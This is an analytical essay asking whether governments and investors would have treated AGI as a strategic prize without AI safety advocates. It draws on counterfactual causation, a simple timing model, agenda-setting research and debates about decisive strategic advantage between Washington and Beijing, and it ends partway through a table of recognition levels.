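# Whether states and investors would have recognized AGI's strategic importance without advocates

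## The claim and what it would have to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across essentially all cognitive work. The companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek, are called frontier labs. The AI safety community consists of researchers, writers, funders and campaigners whose stated purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Its members act as advocates when they tell officials, investors or the public how much AGI matters. Critics, many of them inside the community, object that this advocacy also persuades powerful people that it is worth getting AGI before others do. A common reply is that those people would have reached that conclusion anyway, from the labs' own publicity, startling new models or their intelligence services, so the advocates changed little.

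Some of these terms are used loosely. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, notes that people use "AGI" for anything from an effectively omniscient computer to a chatbot that usually gets its facts right, and official documents are often no stricter. The safety community is also split. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, describes one camp that wants to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "safely" and another that rejects the race, so on his account the advocates never had a single message.

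The side effect arises because it is hard to explain why AGI would be dangerous without explaining that it would be powerful. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky 2023) illustrates this with a story about someone who wants a friend to take AI risk seriously. (Holden Karnofsky then helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.) The speaker wants to convey that AI could become very powerful within their lifetimes and that building it hastily could be dangerous. The speaker starts with the first claim because the friend will not care about the danger without accepting that AI could be powerful. The first claim is also easier to understand, so the friend mainly remembers that one and sets out to make sure that the right people or countries build AI first.

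Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen in "multiple significant instances", but he gave no examples, so readers can't check them. He worried most about people in and around government, especially in national security, where he saw a culture obsessed with staying ahead of other countries. He had chosen the title of his essay series on "the most important century" partly because such a long time frame seemed less likely to excite these readers. Two days after he published, a commenter named Peter Slattery countered that everyone on LinkedIn was already reading about ChatGPT, so a post about AI safety was now unlikely to be what alerted someone to AI's potential and led them to speed up its development.

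The dispute intensified in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Larks, 2024) reported the recommendation on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in AI safety write. One reader, sapphire, replied that "we contributed to this" and pointed to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that Aschenbrenner would have written it if the community had not existed. Another reader asked whether the community had made Aschenbrenner write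 it the way he did.

Two other commenters in the thread were blunter. One called the proposal a predictable result of a movement that had always tried to convince people that superintelligent AI was imminent and immensely powerful. The other replied that silence would probably not have helped, since that part is "kind of obvious as it starts happening". Neither offered evidence about what the commissioners had read.

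### Why repeating a public idea can still do harm

Almost nothing that advocates told governments about AGI was secret, but public information can still be harmful. Some years earlier, in *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) had defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. One type is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a particularly potent idea increases risk even when the idea is already public.

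Bostrom's reason is that an adversary "faces a vast search task" in finding which of the countless ways of doing harm are most likely to work, and anyone who points to the most potent few does much of that search for them. In his example, a country's public debate dwells on defending against viral attack, and an enemy may infer that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. The better the defenders become at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to the attacker.

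A ministry deciding which technologies to back also has a search problem, though it is not an adversary in this sense. Quantum computing, fusion and synthetic biology all have promoters. An advocate who argues, with evident sincerity, that one technology could end the world narrows the search considerably. The sincerity may matter because officials can dismiss a company's talk of AGI as marketing more easily than a warning from someone with nothing to sell.

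Bostrom's paper also offers some support for the other side. An attention hazard requires a listener who has not finished searching. Showing that something is possible can also encourage others to replicate it. Bostrom's example is the nuclear bomb, and a lab does roughly the same when it releases a model that surprises everyone. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the idea is valuable. That is a reason not to suppress the subject, but it is not an argument against leaving it alone. He did not estimate how common or serious any of these hazards are.

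### The claim in five steps

Spelled out, the reply that states and investors would have found out anyway has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The labs' own promotion, capability jumps (public results, such as AlphaGo or ChatGPT, that show AI doing something most observers did not expect yet) and intelligence services would each have been enough to alert states and investors. A government or fund that received one of these signals clearly, heard nothing from advocates and did not react would count against that signal.
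2. These sources would have done so at about the same time. Evidence that a state or investor acted years before any of them would have moved it would refute this.
3. They would have conveyed the same idea, namely AGI as a prize whose first owner gains a lasting advantage. Records showing that officials who relied on these sources came away thinking of AI only as a useful industry would refute this.
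4. The sources do not themselves depend on advocates. Proof that lab founders, or the analysts who briefed ministers, took their belief in AGI from the safety community would refute this.
5. So the marginal effect of the advocates' messages, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them, is small. A major decision that turned on an advocate's message, and that nothing else was about to prompt, would refute the conclusion directly.

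The word "each" makes the first premise stronger than the conclusion needs. One source would be enough if it came in time, conveyed the idea of AGI as a prize and arose independently of advocates. A defender could drop intelligence services and rest the case on ChatGPT, but could not combine the early date of one source with the right idea from another. If a premise fails, that leaves the size of the effect open and does not show that the effect was large.

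Some forum writers make a shorter argument that doesn't need the third premise. They say governments already do most of what a believer in AGI would want them to do to speed up AI, so convincing them about AGI in particular adds little. Whether this argument works depends on what a government would do differently if it came to see AGI as a decisive prize.

### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

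Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting and policy, made an influential form of the default-response argument in 2023. He objected to stories about AI risk in which humanity pays no attention until it is too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer whose essays did most to start the community, had argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event after which everyone would know it was time to act. Barnett pointed to events in 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI, the British AI safety summit, a congressional hearing, a statement by leading scientists about extinction, and an open letter calling for a pause. These came while AI was still relatively harmless and its economic effects were tiny. He argued that the timing strongly suggested the main cause was advances in language models, not a special push from effective altruists.

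Timing is reasonable evidence, but advocates organized both the extinction statement and the pause letter, so Barnett's list mixes the default response with the advocacy he wanted to separate from it. He was also answering a somewhat different question. He expected governments to regulate AI's dangers, which they could do without ever thinking of AGI as something to compete for.

Some advocates find this argument comforting, but it also suggests that their warnings did little good, since a society that notices AGI's importance by default may notice its dangers by default too. Anyone who thinks advocacy greatly improved safety but left the race unchanged has to explain why it affected only safety. Karnofsky made a somewhat weaker claim. In a footnote, he imagined a world without any awareness-raising, with close to zero awareness of the major risks and perhaps more time before dangerous AI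 arrived, and judged it worse on balance.

Seth Herd's argument in *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* relies on the state's monopoly on force. He expects governments to notice what is happening before AGI changes the physical balance of power. A state could notice years later than it would have with advocates and still meet that deadline. Other writers apply similar reasoning to companies. They grant that Bostrom and the safety community helped convince Elon Musk that AI was hugely important before he co-founded OpenAI. They still regard a race among several firms as the default path in a market economy, though perhaps with a different pitch to billionaires and on a different timeline. The possible difference in timeline matters because the second premise is about timing.

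Landau-Taylor, an analyst at the research firm Bismarck Analysis, rejects the whole line of thought. He says advocates inspired the labs they now fear by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI is achievable and supremely powerful, and that they are repeating the mistake with Western governments. He expects Washington to drive research for military purposes, as it has with every powerful technology it came to believe in over the past hundred years. He recalls raising the danger in 2013 with two leaders of the movement, one of them the head of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both already knew the "arms race" argument and thought it entirely plausible that their campaign would make things worse. He acknowledges that he had imagined competition with foreign projects, rather than the competition for profit that emerged between American companies. His opponents could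 also use his generalization about Washington. If the government pursues every technology whose importance it grasps, someone other than the advocates might have convinced it that AI was important.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, distrusts this style of reasoning. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) describes a pattern he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people treat an outcome as so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and then become a significant force pushing the world toward it. A second *What just happened?* post applies this to the launch of ChatGPT. He expects that the team told themselves that someone else would release such a product if they did not. But he writes that the most likely "someone else" was another group of researchers who also professed to care about alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and were using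 the same excuse. If that is right, the substitutes were not independent, and citing one as proof that another made no difference counts the same community twice. Ngo is describing labs, though, and ministries and investment funds may have had more outside sources to draw on.

He nonetheless lists trying to make the US government take AGI "much more seriously" among the community's current mistakes. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to him, argues that this is probably not a mistake, because there are few other ways to deal with labs such as Musk's xAI. Both positions assume that advocates can affect how seriously the government takes AGI, and they differ on whether that effect is good.

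*A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, makes a similar charge from outside the community. It argues that the idea of treating advanced computing power as a strategic chokepoint, which American policymakers later applied to China, gained its early popularity in AI alignment circles. It credits Bostrom with seeding some of these ideas "indirectly", which leaves room for many other influences.

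Part of the disagreement is about what governments have recognized. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* distinguishes a general technology race with China, which its author takes to be the prevailing view in Washington, from an existential race to superintelligence. The author thinks the most dangerous government is one that only partly understands the situation, seeing the advantage AGI might confer but regarding China, rather than the AI, as the threat. If so, an advocate could do damage by bringing an official who already cared a great deal about AI to this view, and evidence that states were spending heavily on AI before the advocacy would not rule that out.

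*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* is a short piece of fiction that imagines the alternative, a world where nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Investment starts far more slowly, language models spread through back offices without years of hype, and governments don't notice. Then the large technology companies discover how well bigger models work, invest billions of dollars by 2027 and reach a more explosive ending with less attention to safety. In this story states and investors notice late, contrary to the second premise, yet the delay provides no useful time. The author says that none of it is evidence. The story also removes the labs along with the advocates' messages, so a reader cannot tell which absence causes the delay.

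## How to work out what difference advocates made

Advocates could have changed whether a government paid attention to AGI, when it did so, how much attention it paid, and what form that attention took. People who disagree about advocates' influence are often thinking of different effects. For example, someone who says that Washington would have noticed AGI anyway may well be right, but without advocates it might have noticed five years later, or been interested in productivity rather than a race with China.

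The philosopher David Lewis drew a similar distinction. His 1973 theory of causation was based on the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that he later proposed that one event influences another when changes to the first would alter "whether, when, and how" the second occurs. Critics thought this counted too many things as causes. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay but did not cause the fire. Similarly, advocates who brought a government's interest in AGI forward by two years caused the head start but not the interest. The head start could still matter a great deal, because without it safety researchers might have had two more years to work without a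 race.

### When more than one cause would have been enough

In overdetermination, several causes act together, and each would have been sufficient alone. For example, two roommates each set an alarm for seven, both alarms go off, and either would have woken them. In preemption, one cause produces the effect first, and others would have produced it later. For example, one roommate buys milk on the way home, and the other, who had meant to buy some, sees it in the fridge and stays in.

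Removing just one alarm would not have changed the outcome, but removing both would have. With a longer list of things that might have alerted Washington, it is easy to dismiss each one because the others would have been enough, and to conclude wrongly that nothing caused the government to notice AGI.

Preemption is probably the more common situation with advocates, since many of them were talking about AGI years before ChatGPT. Its two varieties leave different evidence. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's flies through the spot where it stood. In another, two assassins agree that one of them will shoot a dictator, and one holds fire after seeing the other shoot. A historian can find Billy's rock, but the assassin who held fire left no bullet. Similarly, an intelligence analyst who learns that a minister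 has already read an advocate's memo on AGI may not bother to write one. If an archive contains only the advocate's memo, that could be because nobody else would have raised the subject, or equally because others left it alone once somebody had.

Philosophers often discuss a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. They describe it with three rules: Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, Billy's hits if he throws it and hers does not hit, and the bottle breaks if either rock hits. To find out who broke the bottle, they hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed and take away Suzy's throw. The bottle survives, so Suzy broke it. To find out what difference she made, they take away her throw and let the other rules run, and Billy's rock breaks the bottle slightly later. A minister's note that an advocate's briefing had changed the minister's mind would show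 that the advocate caused the change, as Suzy caused the bottle to break. That may be enough for critics who want to assign blame, but someone deciding whether to give the next briefing also needs to know whether something else would have changed the minister's mind anyway.

Another of Lewis's examples helps with the question of whether advocates shaped the form that attention took. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer, advance. They would have followed a different order from the major, but not from the sergeant. We can similarly ask what a government would have done if advocates had given it a different message, for example that the United States and China should build AGI together or not at all. If its policy would have been different, the advocates influenced it, even though many other people were also telling the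 government that AI mattered.

Governments are less predictable than soldiers. For uncertain cases, Lewis asked whether the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. He imagined a bomb that explodes if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks, and a dial that sets how many clicks are enough. If someone turns the dial to make an explosion more likely and the bomb goes off, that person helped cause the explosion, even though it might have happened anyway. A simple model can treat advocates as turning a similar dial.

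### A simple model of timing

Suppose that sources other than advocates alert a state to AGI's strategic importance at random moments, at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year. The chance that the state has still not noticed after *t* years is e^(−λt), and its expected wait is 1/λ years. If advocates independently alert the state at a rate of μ (mu) a year, the combined rate is λ + μ, and the expected wait falls by μ/(λ(λ + μ)) years to 1/(λ + μ). The rates below are illustrative, not estimates.

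If λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, the wait falls by four months, from 2 years to 1.67. If other sources are scarcer, so that λ is only 0.1 and μ is unchanged, the wait falls by five years, from 10 to 5. The same amount of advocacy shortens the wait 15 times as much because there are fewer other sources to do the same thing.

If λ is again 0.5, but 0.3 of it comes from labs that would not exist without advocates, then removing the advocates removes that 0.3 as well as their own 0.1. The total falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The wait is then 5 years without advocates, compared with 1.67 years with them. The difference has grown from 4 months to 40, even though the advocates have briefed no additional ministers. Whether the labs got their belief in AGI from advocates could therefore matter more than anything advocates told governments directly. The difference is 40 months only if nobody would have founded similar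 labs in their place. If such labs replaced half of the 0.3, the wait without advocates would be 2.86 years and the difference about 14 months.

The effect varies a lot around these averages. In the four-month case, advocates reach the state before any other source only one time in six, and otherwise they make no difference to the date. When they do come first, they bring attention forward by two years on average, and a sixth of two years is four months. A small average effect is therefore compatible with both one government that advocates plainly alerted years early and many that they did not affect at all.

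If there is a deadline for recognizing AGI's importance, a delay can mean missing it. Herd argues that governments will notice before AGI shifts the physical balance of power, which sets such a deadline. If the deadline is three years away, advocates raise the chance of noticing in time from 78 to 83 percent in the four-month case and from 26 to 45 percent where other sources of attention are scarce. Where most of the other attention comes from labs that depend on advocates, the chance rises from 45 to 83 percent.

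The model leaves out the strength of attention, so a state that opens a small AI office counts the same as one that starts a crash program. One remedy is to give each idea its own λ. Company announcements and growth forecasts might quickly spread the view that AI is a useful industry, which would resemble the four-month case. If those sources rarely conveyed the idea of AGI as a prize, that idea would resemble the five-year case. A single λ for "attention to AI" would hide this difference.

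Rivals also react to each other. If advocates alert Washington and Washington announces a program, Beijing will hear about it, so the advocates may lead both governments to recognize AGI's importance sooner. The sources are also not independent. ChatGPT, for example, reached journalists, investors and officials at about the same time. If five sources each have a rate of 0.1 but all react to the same event, their combined rate is 0.1. Adding the rates to get 0.5 will make the advocates look far less important than they were.

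The assumption of constant rates, by contrast, probably overstates the difference advocates made, at least for recent advocacy. A capability jump can raise λ so sharply that almost every state notices soon afterward. If ChatGPT's release was such a jump, an advocate who spoke to a ministry one month before it could have made that ministry notice little more than a month sooner.

### Events and the people who interpret them

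Adding λ and μ also implies that a startling event has the same effect whether or not anyone is there to interpret it. Research on how issues reach governments gives some reason to doubt this. The political scientist John Kingdon published the standard framework in 1984. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. AI is ambiguous in this sense, since a ministry can see it as an industry, a weapon or a danger.

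Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream consists of the conditions competing for officials' attention, the policy stream contains proposals that experts have worked out, and the politics stream includes elections, interest groups and the national mood. Now and then the streams come together in a policy window, a short period in which an issue can get onto the agenda. "Policy entrepreneurs" try to use these windows, and they do better if they have a proposal ready, because attention usually moves on before anyone can write one.

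Policy windows often open after a focusing event. Kingdon used the term loosely, for anything from a disaster to a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, narrowed it to sudden, relatively rare events that harm a particular place or community, or reveal possible harm to it, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) concluded in *During Disaster* that even COVID-19 lacked the classic features of a focusing event, partly because it unfolded slowly and experts had expected it. They counted mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020, and concluded that the pandemic still had a profound effect on both agendas.

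The release of ChatGPT only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and public, but it did no obvious harm to any particular community, and many people took it as good news. AI progress as a whole looks more like the slow accumulation of evidence that DeLeo and colleagues contrast with sudden disasters. They also report research suggesting that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem builds up, rather than after single events. A government that ignored AlphaGo and reacted to ChatGPT might have been reacting both to the release and to the evidence that had built up before it.

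Events also differ in how much they change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, while school shootings in the United States get onto the agenda but seldom change policy. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents studied changed the dominant issues in their field, and that organized groups often tried to expand or contain an issue afterward. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, summarizes the finding that an event's effect depends on existing public interest, how clear its causes and harms are, and whether groups are ready to mobilize. In a later workshop paper, Birkland adds that an event gives advocates material for more effective arguments.

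So a capability jump and a prepared advocate may achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. In that case, removing the advocates also weakens the jump's effect, and λ shrinks along with μ even if every lab would have existed without them. But the interpreters may not have needed to come from the safety community. Signé cites research describing large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", which draw attention to some AI issues over others, present their platforms as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. A company with a new model to sell has a strong reason to explain to officials why the model matters, though its explanation might differ from a safety advocate's.

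### How to test a claim about a single history

Nobody can rerun the past decade without the advocates. Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers who can't run an experiment can check a causal claim in only two ways. They can imagine the same case without the supposed cause or look for real cases that lack it.

Counterfactuals are open to abuse. The political scientist Jack Levy observes that leaders use them to defend their policies and to distance themselves from failed ones. Advocates may be similarly tempted to claim a great deal of influence when raising money and to disclaim it when critics complain about an AGI race. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) replies to skeptics that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, because both depend on their assumptions, logic and fit with the evidence.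 *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) collects counterfactual arguments about cases such as the confrontation with Hitler and the Cuban missile crisis, along with a commentary on the psychological biases involved.

Fearon's main requirement is that the imagined change be compatible with everything the argument holds fixed. He calls this "cotenability", a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He illustrates it with the claim that a "cult of the offensive", the belief that striking first brought a huge advantage, helped cause the First World War. Stephen Van Evera imagined leaders in 1914 who knew that defense was stronger, and concluded that they would have mobilized more slowly and probably kept the conflict local. Scott Sagan objected that great powers with purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies,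 and that this might have led to other wars. The same sort of objection can be made to imagining a world without an AI safety community but with OpenAI, Anthropic and ChatGPT exactly as they were.

Advocates could have made a difference even if somebody was bound to start worrying about superintelligence eventually. As Fearon points out, a cause can be inevitable and still have effects.

Fearon expects small causes to meet the requirement more easily than big ones. Imagining that an adviser missed one meeting takes fewer changes to history than imagining that nobody ever wrote about AI risk. But the historian also has to follow the imagined history for long enough. Alfred Stepan argued that Brazil's president, João Goulart, helped bring about the military coup of 1964 through avoidable choices, since no coalition strong enough to overthrow the government existed until shortly before. Fearon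 thought Stepan's analysis stopped too early. If no civilian could have governed for long in Brazil's political stalemate, other choices might have saved Goulart only for a while. Likewise, a historian who finds that one briefing put AGI into a national strategy would have to ask whether the ministry would have added it anyway a year later, after the next model release.

The order of events is often the easiest to check. A ministry that acted before it heard from advocates was not responding to them directly, though it may have heard their ideas from someone else. Where records cover a longer period, statisticians can test whether one group's attention to a topic helps predict another's. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, did this with about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 from members of Congress, and articles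 from the *New York Times*. Public attention predicted attention in Congress, both for AI in general and for its economic side, but not for its ethical implications. Schiff warns that such methods can only suggest causation. If the public and Congress were both reacting to the same news, whichever reacted faster would seem to lead. The same kind of test could use advocates' publications in place of public tweets, but it would have the same weakness.

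Comparing governments that had much contact with advocates to those that had little would avoid some of these problems. The best evidence that states would have noticed AGI's importance anyway would be a government that had hardly any contact but came to see AGI as a prize just as early. Fearon warns that other causes must not vary along with contact. A researcher interviewed by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, found that American states were less likely to adopt AI policies between 2018 and 2022 when inflation or unemployment rose, and more likely to do so when Democrats controlled the whole state government. Any comparison of states by their contact with advocates would have to allow for those influences. It would also have to allow for advocates' preference for governments that already seem interested, which would exaggerate the advocates' effect. Copying between governments could instead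 hide that effect, because a government that had no contact with advocates may imitate one they persuaded.

Documents can provide more evidence of why officials made a particular decision. Political scientists call the close study of such evidence process tracing, and they grade each clue by how much it could prove. If an advocate's argument moved a minister, it must have reached the minister before the decision. An explanation that fails this "hoop test" is ruled out, but passing shows little, because ministers hear many arguments. A minute that gives the advocate's argument as the reason would be a "smoking gun", but its absence would not rule out the advocate's influence, since officials do not write everything down. A speech that borrows one of the advocates' favorite phrases is weak evidence, called a "straw in the wind". In social science, single clues that confirm one explanation and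 eliminate the rest are rare, and they are even harder to find when both explanations could be true, as they could be if ChatGPT and the advocates each influenced officials.

Even conclusive evidence that advocates prompted a decision mostly shows who prompted it, not whether it would have happened anyway. The most valuable documents for judging that may be ones that indicate what the ministry would have done without advocates, such as a draft strategy it had begun before it met any, or a proposal based on company forecasts that it had already turned down.

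Published strategies are easier to obtain than drafts. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used Kingdon's framework to analyze 63 documents that the US government published between 2016 and 2020. The events and indicators in them were overwhelmingly economic and geopolitical, with little about ethical or social harm. This counts against the idea that warnings of danger drove American policy in those years. It is less useful as evidence about whether advocates strengthened the interest in competition. In a story like Karnofsky's, the listener remembers only that AI will be powerful, so a warning could influence policy and the documents would still focus on economics and geopolitics. The reasons a government is willing to publish may also differ from its actual reasons.

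Field experiments avoid most of these problems, because random assignment makes the groups comparable before anyone receives a message. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment that tested different messages on American state legislators. Such an experiment can measure whether an email gets a legislator's office to engage with AI policy. To measure what the office would have learned from other sources a year later, researchers would also need to keep a group they don't contact and check on it then.

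## AI as a broadly useful technology and AGI as a decisive prize

A government that wants its factories to use more software will have a very different budget and risk of conflict from one that wants to build superintelligence before its rivals do. The two aims rest on different theories of how a technology makes a country powerful.

### Gains from spreading a technology

A general-purpose technology is one, like electricity, that brings benefits as it spreads slowly through many sectors. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding built a theory of national power on this idea in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). As Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, Ding argues that countries rise by adopting such technologies across the whole economy. Many earlier scholars thought that countries rose by being first to dominate a few new industries, such as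 textiles in the First Industrial Revolution or chemicals in the Second. In one of Ding's cases, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more because it spread machine tools, and the skills to use them, through most of its manufacturing.

A government that accepts this theory would train large numbers of ordinary engineers and help hospitals and small manufacturers adopt AI. It would worry less about whether a rival's best model was a few months ahead. It would also have little reason to keep research secret, because secrecy would stop the technology from spreading.

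Ding thinks such a government has plenty of time. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI, 2026), he reports finding that more than ten general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through better communications, transport and logistics rather than striking new weapons. If AI takes a decade or more to alter national power, restricting China's access to advanced chips does less good, and China has time to build its own chip industry and supply chains that future restrictions cannot reach. Ding also doubts that China would win by matching American models, because its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

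The obvious difficulty with comparing AI to electric motors is that AI can do AI research. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* describes the resulting fear that progress could happen almost entirely inside data centers, without depending on the wider economy, and take the rest of the world by surprise. A country could then fall hopelessly behind even if its factories were adopting last year's models on schedule. The essay argues that this is unlikely, because a data center full of geniuses, largely cut off from the economy, probably would not work out how to cure Alzheimer's or design mosquito-sized killer drones.

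In his reply, Ding cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to reorganize their jobs around supervising AI agents. Ding expects an entire economy or army to need far longer to adapt. But the engineers did adapt, and a lead inside a lab requires only the lab to do so. One reader of the post complained that Ding was dismissing the possibility of very rapid improvement.

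A third position accepts more of the objection. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organizational change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found safe ways to shorten them. Two of them had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even technologies as transformative as electricity were "normal" in this sense.

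They also take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. But those agents worked alone, and AI could greatly speed up human researchers without being able to write an acceptable paper by itself.

Kapoor and colleagues observe that many AI company CEOs expect superintelligence to overcome such bottlenecks, and that some of the industry's strongest critics agree. An official could therefore have picked up this belief from either group.

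### A lead that grows

Bostrom gave the opposing view its standard name, "decisive strategic advantage", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, which requires technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination".

1. One country gets ahead, perhaps by only a few months, in building AI that can do AI research as well as people can.
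2. It runs many fast copies of this AI as researchers. They build a better AI, which builds a better one still, a process known as recursive self-improvement.
3. The gap in capability widens, because the rival still depends on slower human researchers.
4. The leader uses the gap to gain control, for example by disabling the rival's military command systems with cyberattacks, and then prevents anyone from catching up.

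In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI about a year later, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage".

A short lead might be decisive if AI progress becomes fast enough. Suppose China follows the same path as the United States three months later, and an index of capability doubles every year. The United States is then ahead by a factor of 2^(3/12), or about 1.19. If AI researchers speed up progress so much that the index doubles every month, the same lead becomes a factor of 2^3, or 8. With weekly doubling, it becomes 2^13, or more than 8,000. These growth rates are illustrative, and nobody knows how much military power a doubling would bring. If growth then returns to its old pace, the factor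 falls back to 1.19 three months later, once China has been through the same burst, so the leader has to use its advantage before then.

In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became 1,000 times more productive. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A superpower starts with far more than a billion dollars, so it would need a smaller jump in capability to gain that advantage.

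A government that expects such a jump has reason to gather chips, electricity and researchers into one project, conceal its results and guard its models against theft. It also has about as much reason to slow its rival as to speed up its own work. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the US president, proposed "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project. In 2026 Anthropic argued that a shortage of computing power was what limited Chinese labs' ability to keep up, and called for stronger efforts to keep restricted chips from them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted in 2025 that other people's proposals went as far as military preemption to stop anyone from building AGI.

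Governments may already do much of what a believer in AGI would want, since subsidies for chip factories and data centers make sense whether AI is a broadly useful technology or a decisive prize. But a secret national project, or a plan to sabotage a rival's, makes sense only if being first matters enormously. An official who already favored the subsidies could still come to support very different policies after hearing the argument that AGI is decisive.

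Critics of the prize view mostly dispute that a lead would last. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, much as the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He also reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three months, even as the United States tightened its export controls.

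Defenders can reply that the bomb did not speed up research on better bombs. If AI does speed up AI research, a follower could remain three months behind and be helpless for those three months. Wang allows for this by making an exception for an immediately decisive advantage.

But the leader would still have to use its AI in time. Graylin notes that the US military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for national security work, and that it reportedly planned recent operations against Iran using a 20-month-old model. He argues that the leader's advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless it was willing to launch an all-out attack with an untested system. Mateusz adds that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far more powerful than its opponents.

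The view of AGI as a decisive prize depends heavily on how fast AI can improve itself and on what a government would be willing to do with a brief advantage. A reasonable official could believe that AI will transform the economy and still reject this view. Officials who accepted it could start a race even if they were wrong.

### How AGI might shift power between Washington and Beijing

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) examines a world in which AGI exists or soon will. He argues that building AGI would not automatically make a state geopolitically dominant. The state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which means finding valuable tasks that AGI can do at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that might sometimes prove unworkable.

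AGI might shift power by boosting economic growth, giving one country more influence over the world's information, or providing new military capabilities. It could also have indirect political effects, or escape human control on a large scale. A loss of control might well weaken the country that built the system, so being first could be a disadvantage.

Stokes also considers how each government's choices would change across three periods: when both are pursuing AGI, when one state is close to it or has it, and when both have it. The prize view gives most weight to the time when only one state has AGI. Stokes warns that these periods could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved, in which case leaders might not know whether they were ahead or behind.

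His recommendations are a hedge. He wants Washington to balance near-term and long-term AI investments and discuss AGI with Beijing, but also to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. A planner can evidently support some of the prize view's most aggressive policies as insurance, without believing that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world. So a leaked sabotage plan would be weaker evidence of that belief than it might seem.

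### Four recognition levels

The four levels of recognition below range from treating AI as a useful industry to treating AGI as a decisive prize. Each comes with the kinds of evidence that would support it.

| Recognition level | Words | Budgets | Organization | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is a useful sector | Jobs, exports, productivity | Grants and tax breaks like those for other industries | A science or industry ministry | Ordinary business confidentiality |
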